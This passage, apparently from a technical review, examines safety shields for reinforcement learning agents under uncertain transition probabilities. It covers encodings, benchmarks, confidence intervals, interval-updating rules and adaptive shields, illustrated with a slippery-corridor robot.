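"Every admissible $T$" covers infinitely many distributions, which the researchers reduce to a finite list in two ways. The vertex encoding checks only the corners of the uncertainty set, where the adversary has pushed the probabilities to their bounds. This is enough because the worst case always lies at a corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

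The dual encoding replaces the adversary's minimisation by a maximisation with the same answer. For each state and action, it adds a number $\lambda$ and non-negative numbers $b_{s'}$ and $c_{s'}$ for each next state, with

$$\lambda + b_{s'} - c_{s'} \leq x_{s'}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \max\ \lambda + \sum_{s'} \big(\ell(s,a,s')\,b_{s'} - u(s,a,s')\,c_{s'}\big).$$

Any numbers that satisfy the first condition give a lower bound on the worst-case value, so the program needs to find only one good set. For a fast step in the corridor where the next cell has a value of 0.9, setting $\lambda = 0.9$, $c_{\text{pit}} = 0.9$ and the rest to zero gives $0.9 - 0.02\times 0.9 = 0.882$, which is the worst case. The size of the encoding is proportional to the number of transitions.

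In their small example, a robot can reach its goal with one fast action, which succeeds with probability 0.78, or by taking a safer medium action twice. Every probability has a range of plus or minus $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a required probability of 0.65, the program allows only the fast action, although the medium action is safer at each step. The fast action's success probability drops by 0.1 once, to a worst case of 0.68, while the medium action's drops by 0.1 at each of its two steps, which brings the worst case for reaching the goal below 0.65. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or a requirement of 0.6, the program allows both actions. Wide ranges therefore tend to favour short, risky routes over long, careful ones.

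The researchers also ran the program on four sets of benchmarks: aircraft collision avoidance, a semi-autonomous vehicle, a grid with obstacles and a warehouse. They measured permissiveness as the share of actions the controller allows, counting only reachable non-target states with at least two actions. In the corridor, this share would be 55%, 65%, 85% and 100% for the four upper limits in the first table.

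| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Allowed by a single policy | Allowed by the multi-strategy | Vertex encoding | Dual encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 10 | 328 | 4,739 | 25.11% | 98.40% | 4.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Aircraft 12 | 453 | 6,498 | 26.25% | 98.72% | 22.7 s | 5.6 s |
| Aircraft 14 | 640 | 9,583 | 26.19% | 99.33% | 145.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle 5 | 279 | 999 | 33.33% | 96.73% | 0.6 s | 5.3 s |
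| Vehicle 6 | 411 | 1,503 | 33.33% | 97.48% | 46.3 s | 218.6 s |
| Vehicle 7 | 567 | 2,103 | 33.33% | 97.47% | 2,564.7 s | 4,030.2 s |
| Obstacles 5; 1000 | 73,025 | 73,299 | 23.68% | 67.11% | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| Obstacles 6; 100 | 11,336 | 11,760 | 24.14% | 74.14% | 1.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Obstacles 6; 1000 | 113,036 | 113,460 | 24.14% | 74.14% | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse 250 | 2,762 | 3,785 | 50.00% | 99.95% | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
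| Warehouse 500 | 5,512 | 7,535 | 50.00% | 99.98% | 0.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Warehouse 1000 | 11,012 | 15,035 | 50.00% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

Both encodings always reach the same permissiveness. The dual encoding is faster when actions have many possible outcomes, and the vertex encoding is faster otherwise. On the largest aircraft model, the dual encoding needs about 60,000 constraints, compared with 2.8 million for the vertex encoding.

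The number of states is a poor predictor of run time. The largest obstacle model takes seconds because only a few dozen of its 113,036 states offer any choice. The largest vehicle model has only 567 states but takes 43 minutes with the better encoding.

The high percentages are less impressive than they look. A single policy allows only one action per state, the lowest possible score, so any multi-strategy would match or beat it. The benchmarks also keep the width of the ranges fixed, so only the small robot example shows how much freedom wider ranges remove. The program also counts every allowed action equally, whether or not it is useful to a learning agent. Huynh's group gives a weighted version, much like Dräger's penalties, but leaves tests with learning agents to future work.

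### When the ranges leave no shield at all

If the ranges are wide enough, even the safest policy fails the worst-case test. In the corridor, this happens when the upper limit for a slow step exceeds about 0.0051, because ten slow steps then carry a risk of more than 5%. The fast range doesn't affect this, since even if its upper limit were 0.9999, the designer could still build a shield that blocked every fast step. Whether a shield exists depends on what the expert knows about the safest actions, and knowledge of the other actions only adds freedom.

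The budget shield requires only the starting state to pass the safety check, so a wide interval far from that state may not matter. The threshold shield of Galesloot and colleagues requires a safe enough action in every state, so one wide interval can remove the guarantee in some states but not others.

Suppose the expert's range for a slow step had been 0.0001 to 0.01. Ten slow steps would then have a worst-case risk of 9.6%. The designer could raise the limit to 10%, which would at least make the accepted risk explicit. But if data later lowered the top of the slow range to 0.002, the robot could take four fast steps instead of one unless someone lowered the limit again. Shortening the look-ahead from ten steps to five would also let the robot move, with a worst-case risk of 4.9%, but the guarantee would then cover only half the crossing.

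The designer could instead rely on the $\kappa$ rule, but it can be permissive where the model is worst. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, it allows fast steps in the first five cells, where even slow steps fail the test. Setting $\kappa$ to zero blocks those fast steps but doesn't restore the 5% guarantee. A designer who uses the rule should record how often it applies, as Brorholt's group did, because they can't tell this from the agent's reward.

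A trusted backup controller can keep the original limit, much as SPIBB falls back on its baseline, provided that the controller is safe. In the corridor, people can check this without a transition model by counting whole crossings. If the backup controller makes 59 crossings in a row without a fall, its risk of a fall per crossing is below 5% at 95% confidence. However, the learning agent has no freedom while the backup is in control, and the runs provide data only on the backup's actions. Many applications have no such controller, or have one whose record comes from different conditions.

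An upper limit of 0.005 for a slow step would be enough, but experts' ranges are often too narrow already, and pressing the expert for a number that makes the calculation work will probably make that worse. If a backup controller exists and always goes slow, its record is a better source. The 59 clean crossings contain 590 slow steps, just enough to bring the upper limit for a slow step below 0.0051 if all the cells are equally slippery.

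## How do the bounds narrow as data arrive?

Simply counting the backup controller's 590 clean slow steps narrowed a range. In general, if the agent takes an action $N$ times in a state and reaches a particular next state $k$ times, the observed frequency $k/N$ is usually near the true probability but rarely equal to it. The designer therefore needs a rule that turns $k$ and $N$ into a range, and a way to combine that range with the expert's.

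Suppose the corridor robot has slipped four times in 1,000 fast steps, an observed frequency of 0.004, which happens to equal the true chance. Suppose also that the floor is equally slippery everywhere, so steps from all ten cells can be pooled to estimate a single slip chance.

### From counts to a range

The simplest rule uses Hoeffding's inequality from 1963. As *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* sets out, the chance that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-2c^2N}$. The same bound holds for falling short by $c$. If the designer accepts a total error of $\delta$, the range is $k/N \pm c$ with

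$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, the corridor's half-width is 0.043, so the range runs from 0 to 0.047. The expert's upper limit of 0.02 is much tighter. If slips stayed this frequent, the robot would need about 7,200 fast steps before Hoeffding's upper limit fell below the expert's. The half-width is so large because it does not depend on $k$, so it has to be wide enough for a probability of 0.5, where frequencies fluctuate most. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is about 0.016 if the true probability is 0.5 and 0.002 if it is 0.004.

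Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields from Clopper-Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the count. The upper limit is the slip chance at which the robot would slip four times or fewer in 1,000 steps with a probability of only $\delta/2$. The lower limit is the slip chance at which four or more slips would have that probability. In formulas,

$$\ell = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\ k,\ N-k+1\right), \qquad u = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\ k+1,\ N-k\right),$$

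where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(x; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $x$. If $k$ is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if $k$ equals $N$, the upper limit is 1.

At 95% confidence, this gives a range of about 0.0011 to 0.0102 for the fast step. The budget shield would then allow three fast steps instead of one, if the upper limit for slow steps stays at the expert's 0.002. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit falls below the expert's 0.02 after 183 fast steps without a slip, or 277 with one. More slips are always worse in the corridor, so the designer could put the whole 5% error allowance on the upper limit. That lowers it to about 0.0091 and allows a fourth fast step. In larger models, though, the designer often can't tell in advance which end of a range the adversary will use.

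*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals with a third, the Wilson score interval with a correction for small samples. In the worst case, where the observed frequency is 0.5, Clopper-Pearson and Wilson both needed fewer samples than Hoeffding to reach the same width. Wilson's intervals were narrower than Clopper-Pearson's for frequencies near 0.5 and wider near 0 and 1. The dangers a shield guards against are usually rare, which favours Clopper-Pearson.

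### Sharing the allowed error

As with an expert's ranges, the guarantee needs all the statistical ranges to hold at the same time, so the usual method divides the total error $\delta$ equally among the transitions. This works because the chance that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. If the corridor has one unknown chance for fast steps and one for slow steps, each gets an error of 2.5%, and the upper limit for a fast step rises from 0.0102 to about 0.0112. If each of the ten cells has its own two chances, each of the twenty gets 0.25%.

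Dividing the allowed error among the transitions requires fairly few extra samples, because the half-width depends on the error only through a logarithm. For the same half-width, Hoeffding's rule needs 1.8 times as many samples at an error of 0.25% as at 5%. Dividing the 5% among a million transitions raises the factor to only 4.7. Collecting enough samples of every transition takes far more effort.

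Meggendorfer and colleagues describe several ways to divide the allowed error probability among fewer estimates. An action with one possible outcome needs no share, and an action with two needs only one, because a range for the chance of slipping also fixes the range for advancing. If the graph alone shows that some action in a state is certain to succeed, an analyst who wants only the best achievable probability can ignore the other actions there. A shield benefits less from ignoring actions, because it has to judge every action the agent might choose. In their experiments, these methods and better intervals together cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

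Suilen and colleagues print a formula for their Hoeffding ranges that divides the half-width, instead of the error probability, by the number of transitions. With this formula, the ranges would become narrower as the model grows, and the paper's claim that they all hold simultaneously with a set probability doesn't follow. In the corridor with forty transitions, a half-width of 0.043 would shrink to about 0.001. It is unclear whether their experiments used this formula.

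### Looking at the data more than once

A 95% interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time if the designer fixes the number of samples in advance and calculates the interval once. A shield that improves during training recalculates the interval repeatedly, and the agent acts on every version, so the chance that at least one version misses the true value is higher than 5%.

Kueffner and colleagues study intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate, which include both Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's. They prove that, for some transition probabilities, an analyst who recalculates such an interval after every sample, forever, is certain to get one that excludes the true probability. They also found that most published methods for estimating MDPs in rounds, including the 2022 method by Suilen's group, use the full allowed error probability in every round,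 which invalidates the methods' proofs. In practice, they could not find an implementation with Hoeffding intervals that failed reliably, because those intervals are so wide.

The Hoeffding version of the shield by Brorholt and colleagues appears to have the same gap. It divides an allowed error of 10% among the transitions and uses the full 10% again at each update. With an update every 1,000 episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes uses nine sets of ranges computed from data. Adding the errors guarantees only 10% confidence that all nine sets hold. The actual confidence is probably much higher because the errors overlap, but the method doesn't prove this.

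One remedy is to divide the error over time as well. The designer fixes a list of sample counts $n_1 < n_2 < \dots$ in advance and uses the error $\delta/h(i)$ at the $i$-th count, where the shares $1/h(i)$ sum to at most 1. With $1/h(i) = 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, the first estimate gets 61% of the error, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. If the first estimate comes after 1,000 fast steps, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.0110 instead of 0.0102. The list refers to samples of the action in question, so if an update falls between two counts, the designer must use the range from the earlier one.

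Halving the share each time seems just as natural, but Kueffner and colleagues show that with evenly spaced estimates the ranges then never close. In the corridor, with an estimate every 1,000 fast steps, Hoeffding's half-width would approach

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.0186$$

and stay there. The upper limit would settle near 0.0226, so no amount of data would ever improve on the expert's 0.02.

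The other remedy is a confidence sequence, a rule whose ranges all hold together at every sample count with probability $1-\delta$. The designer can then look whenever they like. One that Kueffner and colleagues adapted from earlier statistics keeps every slip chance $q$ that satisfies

$$q^k(1-q)^{N-k}\ \geq\ \delta \int_0^1 v^k(1-v)^{N-k}\,dv.$$

The left side is the probability of the observed sequence of slips and successes if the slip chance is $q$. The right side is $\delta$ times the average of that probability over all possible slip chances. The rule rejects $q$ if the left side is less than the right. The probability that it ever rejects the true slip chance is at most $\delta$.

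After 1,000 fast steps with four slips, the remaining range is 0.0002 to 0.0182. The robot still gets only one fast step, as it did with the expert's range. After 2,000 steps with eight slips, the upper limit is about 0.0130 and the robot gets two fast steps.

On 16 benchmark models, Kueffner and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to estimate a probability to a set precision. The rule above needed on average 1.5 times as many as the best method on each model. An improved version of the 2019 method behind the Hoeffding derivation, the only earlier one they consider sound, needed 50 times as many. Their best method bounds the average value of the next states directly, without computing ranges for single transitions, and a shield needs this bound for its $Q_h(s,a)$. The tests covered verification, where the sampler may enter unsafe states freely, and nobody seems to have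 used these sequences in a shield yet.

### Combining the expert's range with the data

The most direct way to combine the expert's range with the range from the data is to take their intersection. If the expert's range contains the true value, the intersection contains it with the same confidence as the data range. After 1,000 steps, the combined range for a fast step is 0.0011 to 0.0102, and both limits come from the data. For slow steps, the expert's upper limit of 0.002 applies much longer. Even with no slips, the robot would need 1,843 slow steps before the Clopper-Pearson upper limit fell below it.

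If the expert is wrong, the intersection may be empty. The expert in the earlier example said that a fast step slips at most 0.005 of the time, when the true chance was 0.03. After 100 fast steps with three slips, the Clopper-Pearson range is 0.0062 to 0.085, which no longer overlaps with the expert's. Either the expert is wrong or the data are unusually misleading. The designer can then drop the expert's range and continue with the data alone.

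Smaller errors in the expert's range are harder to catch. Suppose the true chance of slipping is 0.01 and the robot slips ten times in 1,000 steps. The data give a range of 0.0048 to 0.0183, and its intersection with the expert's range is 0.0048 to 0.005. That looks precise, but even its upper end is only half the true chance. The shield would allow ten fast steps at a calculated risk of 4.9%, while the true risk is 9.6%. A combined range much narrower than the data alone could support is a warning that the intersection is about to become empty.

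The confidence sequence can use the expert's range without depending on it being correct. Its guarantee holds for any weighting in the average on the right side of the rule, as long as the designer fixes the weighting before seeing the data. So the designer can average over the expert's range, 0.001 to 0.02, instead of over all values from 0 to 1. In the corridor, the confidence range after 1,000 steps is then 0.0006 to 0.0130 instead of 0.0002 to 0.0182, and the robot gets two fast steps instead of one. If the expert is wrong, the confidence range is wider but still valid, so the shield becomes too strict rather than unsafe. For the expert who said 0.001 to 0.005 when the true value was 0.03, 30 slips in 1,000 steps would give an upper limit of about 0.098, compared with 0.055 without the expert. Giving some weight to values outside the expert's range would ensure that the confidence range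 still narrows to the true value.

### Linearly updating intervals

The update rule of Suilen and colleagues comes from a 2009 paper on Bayesian statistics by Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin, and its name is linearly updating intervals, or LUI. Let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest strength of a range $[\ell, u]$. After $N$ new samples with $k$ transitions to the next state in question, the new limits are

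$$\ell' = \frac{n\,\ell + k}{n + N}, \qquad u' = \frac{n\,u + k}{n + N}.$$

The strength $n$ depends on whether the data fit the old ranges. For the lower limits, $n$ is $n_{\max}$ if the frequency of every next state is at least its lower limit, and $n_{\min}$ otherwise. For the upper limits, $n$ is $n_{\max}$ if every frequency is at most its upper limit, and $n_{\min}$ otherwise. A mismatch is a prior-data conflict, and the smaller strength lets the limits move faster towards the data. Both strengths then grow by $N$.

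With the expert's range and the default strengths of 5 and 10, the 1,000 fast steps give

$$\ell' = \frac{10 \times 0.001 + 4}{1010} \approx 0.0040, \qquad u' = \frac{10 \times 0.02 + 4}{1010} \approx 0.0042.$$

This range is far too narrow to be a confidence interval. Its width is $n(u-\ell)/(n+N)$, which falls in proportion to $1/N$, while the random error in the observed frequency falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 1,000 steps, the range is 0.0002 wide, about a tenth of the frequency's standard deviation. If the robot had slipped only once, which happens at most about 9% of the time, the range would have been 0.0010 to 0.0012. The range contains the true 0.004 only if the robot slips exactly four times, which happens in about one of five attempts. Raising both strengths to 150 would increase the chance of containing the true value to a little over half.

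This table compares the ranges after 1,000 fast steps with four slips. The last column gives the number of fast steps the budget shield allows at a 5% limit, with the expert's upper limit of 0.002 for slow steps.

| Source of the range | Range for a fast step | Fast steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.001 to 0.02 | 1 of 10 |
| Hoeffding, 95% | 0 to 0.047 | 0 of 10 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 95% | 0.0011 to 0.0102 | 3 of 10 |
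| Confidence sequence, 95% | 0.0002 to 0.0182 | 1 of 10 |
| Confidence sequence weighted by the expert, 95% | 0.0006 to 0.0130 | 2 of 10 |
| LUI, strengths 5 and 10 | 0.0040 to 0.0042 | 10 of 10 |

With the true probabilities, the shield would also allow ten fast steps, so LUI is the only rule here that gives the robot as much freedom as it should have. But LUI doesn't protect the robot if the data are misleading. If the true chance were 0.006, ten fast steps would carry a 5.8% risk, and a LUI shield would allow them about 29% of the time. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that LUI precludes statistical guarantees, and Brorholt's group, who use it by default, accept this.

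LUI also handles an expert's error differently. Suilen's group prove that the new ranges always contain at least one valid probability distribution, so the shield's calculation never fails as it would with an empty intersection. The designer therefore has to look for prior-data conflicts to notice the error. A range can move completely outside its old limits and can also widen. In the three-outcome example, the expert put the chance of the pit at 0.01 to 0.05. If ten steps end in the pit twice, at the edge twice and in the middle of the next cell six times, the range for the pit becomes 0.105 to 0.15, which is slightly wider than before. With only two outcomes, when the slip frequency is above its upper limit, the advance frequency is below its lower limit, so both ends of each range use the smaller strength. The corridor's ranges can therefore move outside their old limits but never widen.

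### How well LUI worked in tests

Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning a model: LUI, Hoeffding ranges, point estimates, and ranges from the established UCRL2 learning algorithm. They used six small problems, including avoiding another aircraft, navigating a slippery grid with traps, choosing among 99 gambles, and playing a betting game. None of the tests used an expert's numbers, so LUI started from its nearly uninformative default ranges. After each update, the researchers computed the policy with the best worst-case performance and evaluated it on the true model.

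LUI found an optimal policy first in all six problems, although the Hoeffding ranges were about as fast on two of them. In the Chain problem, an agent must pass through 30 states in a row, and a failed step sends it back to the start. LUI and the Hoeffding ranges led to wrong actions after about five runs, probably because of misleading early data, but recovered within about 100. UCRL2 led to wrong actions after about 1,000 runs and needed more than 100,000 to recover. Point estimates often overestimated the policy's performance, while the three methods with ranges usually underestimated it.

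These results support using LUI to find good policies quickly, but they are weak evidence for using it in a shield. A policy can be optimal even when some of the ranges miss the true probabilities, and the researchers did not report how often the ranges contained them. The probabilities were also mostly moderate. On the grid, a move succeeds with probability 0.55 and goes in each of the other three directions with probability 0.15, so a few dozen steps are enough to outweigh a starting range of modest strength. This probably explains why changing the strength made little difference there.

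### When the shield only grows

If each new range lies inside the old one, better data can never lead the $\theta$ rule to withdraw an action. Suppose the new uncertainty set $\mathcal{T}'$ is contained in the old set $\mathcal{T}$. With no steps left, both models give every safe state the value 1. If the new values with $k-1$ steps left are at least as high as the old ones, then

$$Q'_k(s,a) = \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}'} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V'_{k-1}(s')\ \geq\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}'} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s')\ \geq\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s') = Q_k(s,a).$$

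The first inequality holds because the new values are no lower, and the second because the adversary has fewer options. Repeating this step shows that no worst-case value ever falls, so every action that met the threshold $1-\theta$ before still meets it. The budget shield can also only gain actions, because the unavoidable risk $\beta$ can only fall and each action uses no more of the budget than before. The reverse argument shows that an optimistic shield's $\theta$ rule can only remove actions. Under coverage, the pessimistic and optimistic shields approach the shield with the true probabilities from opposite sides.

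Successive Clopper-Pearson ranges are not necessarily nested. If the robot takes another 100 fast steps and slips three times, the upper limit rises from 0.0102 to 0.0131, and the budget shield goes from allowing three fast steps back to two. The designer can prevent this by intersecting each new range with all the earlier ones. The intersection is sound only if all the ranges hold simultaneously, which dividing the error over time or using a confidence sequence provides. Kueffner and colleagues note that dividing the error over time permits this intersection. A shield that uses the intersection does not become more cautious after new slips until the evidence is strong enough that the ranges no longer overlap.

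A shield that uses LUI can block actions it previously allowed, because LUI's ranges can shift as data arrive. The early slip described above raises the upper bound to about 7%, so a single fast step exceeds the 5% limit and the threshold shield blocks it in all ten cells. This can also happen later. After the 1,000 steps with four slips, the budget shield allows ten fast steps under the LUI range. If the next 1,000 steps include seven slips, the upper bound rises to about 0.56% and the shield allows only eight.

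The $\kappa$ fallback breaks the pattern even when the ranges are nested. In the earlier example with a limit of 1% and $\kappa$ at 0.02, the fallback allows fast steps in the first cell. If data lower the upper bound on the risk of a slow step from 0.002 to 0.0009, ten slow steps carry a risk of 0.9% and meet the limit. The $\theta$ rule then replaces the fallback and blocks the fast step, although the range for fast steps has not changed. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, the agents' reward dropped at the first update in three of the five environments, probably mainly because the shield switched away from the fallback. The agents had learned under one set of allowed actions, and their reward recovered as they adapted to the new set.

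### When the environment changes

All the guarantees above assume that the true probabilities stay the same. If someone mops the corridor, old data become misleading, and intersecting each new range with the old ones keeps limits that no longer apply. LUI can adapt, but slowly, because its strengths grow with every sample. Suilen and colleagues therefore tested a version that caps the strengths, so that old data gradually count for less.

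One experiment swapped the transition probabilities in the Chain problem after between 100 and 100,000 runs, which turned the best action into the worst. Another changed the chance of winning the betting game from 0.8 to 0.2. In the Chain problem, LUI with a cap was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made it adapt faster. The experiments left out the Hoeffding ranges, whose guarantee has no meaning when the probabilities change. The agents also had to explore partly at random, especially in the Chain problem, since an agent that has settled on one action gets no data about the others.

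Capping $n$ makes the ranges even less trustworthy as bounds. In an action with two outcomes, each update multiplies the width by $n/(n+N)$, and with a capped $n$ this factor no longer approaches 1. With a cap of 1,000 and an update every 100 steps, the range loses 9% of its width at each update. After 50 updates, less than 1% of the width is left, but the estimate still fluctuates as it would with a limited number of samples. The range is useful for following a change, but its width gives almost no indication of how far off the estimate may be.

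Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the guarantee by making a stronger assumption. The transition probabilities may differ from one run to the next, but only by a limited amount that the designer knows. They use ranges that cover both this variation and the error from having few samples to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state under a fixed policy. More data remove the sampling error but not the variation. If the corridor's floor is drier on some days than on others, so that a fast step's slip chance may vary by up to 0.002 around 0.004, its upper limit can never fall below 0.006. The budget shield then never allows more than seven fast steps out of ten, however long the robot collects data. An expert may have to supply the size of the variation, and if the estimate were too low, the guarantee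 would no longer hold.

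## Can a cautious shield still collect the data that would relax it?

A shield may block an action because the range for its risk is wide, but that range narrows only when the agent takes the action. Suppose the expert had put the chance of slipping on a fast step at 0.001 to 0.06 instead of 0.001 to 0.02. The range is still correct, because the true chance is 0.004. A fast step in the last cell now has a worst-case risk of 6%. In the first cell, with nine slow steps to follow, the risk is 7.7%. Slow steps meet the 5% limit everywhere, so the threshold shield allows them and blocks fast steps in all ten cells. The robot then collects data on slow steps only. Even if those data narrowed the chance of slipping on a slow step to zero, a fast step in the last cell would still have a worst-case risk of 6%, so the shield would keep blocking fast steps however many crossings the robot made.

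The trap depends on the exact limit. With an upper limit of 0.04, the shield would allow fast steps in the last six cells, and if the floor is equally slippery everywhere, data from those cells would soon lead it to allow them in the other four. A less knowledgeable expert could also give the robot more freedom. With nearly uninformative ranges for both speeds, the $\kappa$ fallback would allow both, as described earlier. Here the expert's good knowledge of slow steps keeps the $\theta$ rule in force, and that rule blocks fast steps.

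A budget shield that lets the robot randomise avoids this problem in the corridor. Ten slow steps use 1.98 of the 5 percentage points of permitted risk, and replacing one of them with a fast step adds 5.70. The robot can therefore go fast in one cell with probability $3.02/5.70 \approx 0.53$ and stay within the permitted risk. At that rate it takes sixty fast steps in about 113 crossings. If none of them slips, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the slip probability of a fast step falls below 0.06. After 111 fast steps without a slip, the upper limit is below 0.033, and the robot may take one fast step on every crossing.

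This works only if the safest policy leaves part of the risk budget unused. If the expert's upper limit for a slow step were 0.005, ten slow steps would use 4.89 percentage points of the budget, the probability of a fast step would fall to about 0.02, and collecting 60 fast steps would take about 2,800 crossings. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed their shields once, from data they had already sampled, so they did not test this use of the budget.

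### A shield that learns alongside the agent

Brorholt and colleagues (August 2026) ran the whole loop, with the agent's own experience narrowing the ranges. It works as follows:

1. Before the first run, the program builds a shield from the starting ranges, with no data.
2. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the shield allows. With a probability of 5%, it instead takes a random action from the full list, including blocked ones.
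3. The program counts where each action led and updates the agent's reward estimates.
4. After every $u$ runs, it computes new ranges from all the counts and builds a new shield. The default $u$ is 1,000.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-term rewards for every state and action. The ranges come from the LUI rule by default. The shield uses the worst case, with a tolerated risk of 5%, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 and a look-ahead of 100 steps.

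The researchers tested this loop in five simulated environments:

| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a minimum height difference from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal, with slips toward the predator more likely nearby |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals of different value among holes, with slips in random directions |
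| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in |

The experiments covered 21 configurations, each repeated 100 times. One baseline was an agent with no shield that received a penalty for entering unsafe states. The other was an agent with the same kind of shield, computed from the true probabilities.

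The penalty alone did not keep the unshielded agent safe. Its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs in the gravity environment and in 40.1% at the crossroads, because the rewards outweighed the penalty. In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many unsafe runs during training as the one whose shield used the true probabilities. But in the gravity environment it earned less than half as much reward, even though it could ignore the shield on 5% of its steps.

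A map of the states visited in the antlion environment, from one training run per method, shows that agents whose shields used ranges reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the agent whose shield used the true probabilities moved about much more freely. An agent whose shield used point estimates almost never left the area around the start.

The starting values may explain the last result. The point estimates began as if the agent had already seen each possible next state nine times. An action with two possible outcomes, one of them fatal, therefore starts with an estimated risk of 50%, and after 100 trials without the fatal outcome the estimate is still $9/118$, or 7.6%. An expert who was confident and much too pessimistic would have the same effect.

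No expert supplied numbers in these experiments, so the first shield relied mainly on the fallback and the agent could collect varied data before the first update. A shield that started from an expert's ranges might skip this early data collection, as in the corridor, and would then depend much more on the random steps.

### How often to update, and how far to look ahead

The columns of this table stand for the number of runs between updates. Each cell gives the reward of the final policy and its probability of an unsafe run:

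| Environment | 250 runs | 500 runs | 1,000 runs | 1,500 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

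In the crossroads environment, the agent always took the safe road, however long the delay between updates. No single delay was best across the other environments. Frequent updates gave the highest rewards in the sinkholes environment but made the antlion agent's reward negative.

The delay also determines how long the agent trains under the first, mostly permissive shield. With a short delay, the second shield is based on only 250 runs, and it may keep the agent on whatever route those runs happened to cover. This would explain why longer delays helped in the antlion and gravity environments. It doesn't explain the sinkhole results, where the goals are far apart and the outcome depends heavily on which ones the agent finds.

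A longer look-ahead makes the trap worse because uncertainty accumulates with each step, but a shorter one can make the shield useless. At the crossroads, a look-ahead of up to 75 steps gave the agent the same reward and the same 40.1% unsafe rate as having no shield, while with 100 steps or more its final policy was never unsafe. In the gravity environment, a look-ahead of 50 steps gave a reward of 19.36 with 13.2% of runs unsafe. The shield with the true probabilities and a look-ahead of 100 steps gave a similar reward, 19.86, with 4.5% unsafe. Shortening the look-ahead can therefore recover the reward lost to wide ranges, but with about three times as many unsafe runs as the shield with the true probabilities.

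The length of the look-ahead had little effect in the other environments. Aircraft runs end after 20 steps, so a longer look-ahead changes nothing there. In the sinkholes environment, between 3.3% and 3.9% of runs were unsafe at every look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps.

### Why caution sometimes made the aircraft less safe

The worst-case shield's habit of keeping the aircraft agent on a familiar but imperfect route, mentioned earlier, depends largely on the fallback. Suppose there are two routes past the other plane:

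| Route | True risk | Range after some training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8% | 7% to 9% |
| Untried | 3% | 0.5% to 40% |

In the worst case, both routes exceed the 5% limit, so the fallback allows only actions within one percentage point of the safest, the familiar route at 9%. The optimistic shield uses the other ends of the ranges. The familiar route fails the $\theta$ rule at 7% and the untried one passes at 0.5%, so the agent has to try the untried route. As data arrive, that route's range narrows toward 3%, and the agent keeps taking it.

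Random steps don't easily correct this. A random action may take the agent onto the untried route, but at the next step the shield again chooses from the worst-case figures and may send it back. The effect of the update delay fits this explanation, since the aircraft agent was least safe when updates were most frequent and it had the least time to explore beforehand.

### Stepping outside the shield

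Brorholt's group added the random steps because a shield treats an action with too little data the same as one the data show to be dangerous. They also tested a version that drew its random actions only from the allowed list, but the agent then generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough and the restriction made little difference, but in the antlion and gravity environments the agent missed better routes.

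The corridor shows the downside of each kind of exploration. The table is based on the expert's ranges, 0.001 to 0.06 for a fast step and 0.0001 to 0.002 for a slow one, and on the assumption that the robot goes fast whenever it is allowed to.

| Method | Fast steps per crossing | Crossings for 60 fast steps | Worst-case risk per crossing | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shield, no exploration | 0 | Never | 2.0% | 0.50% |
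| Threshold shield, 5% random steps | 0.25 | 240 | 3.4% | 0.59% |
| Budget shield, randomised | 0.53 | 113 | 5.0% | 0.68% |
| Optimistic threshold shield | 10 | 6 | 46% | 3.9% |

Random steps look low-risk here only because the worst action in the corridor is not very dangerous. If the robot could also jump into the pit, taking 5% of its steps at random would make it jump on one step in sixty, and about 15% of crossings would end in the pit. The shield's model represents jumping as fatal, but random exploration ignores the model.

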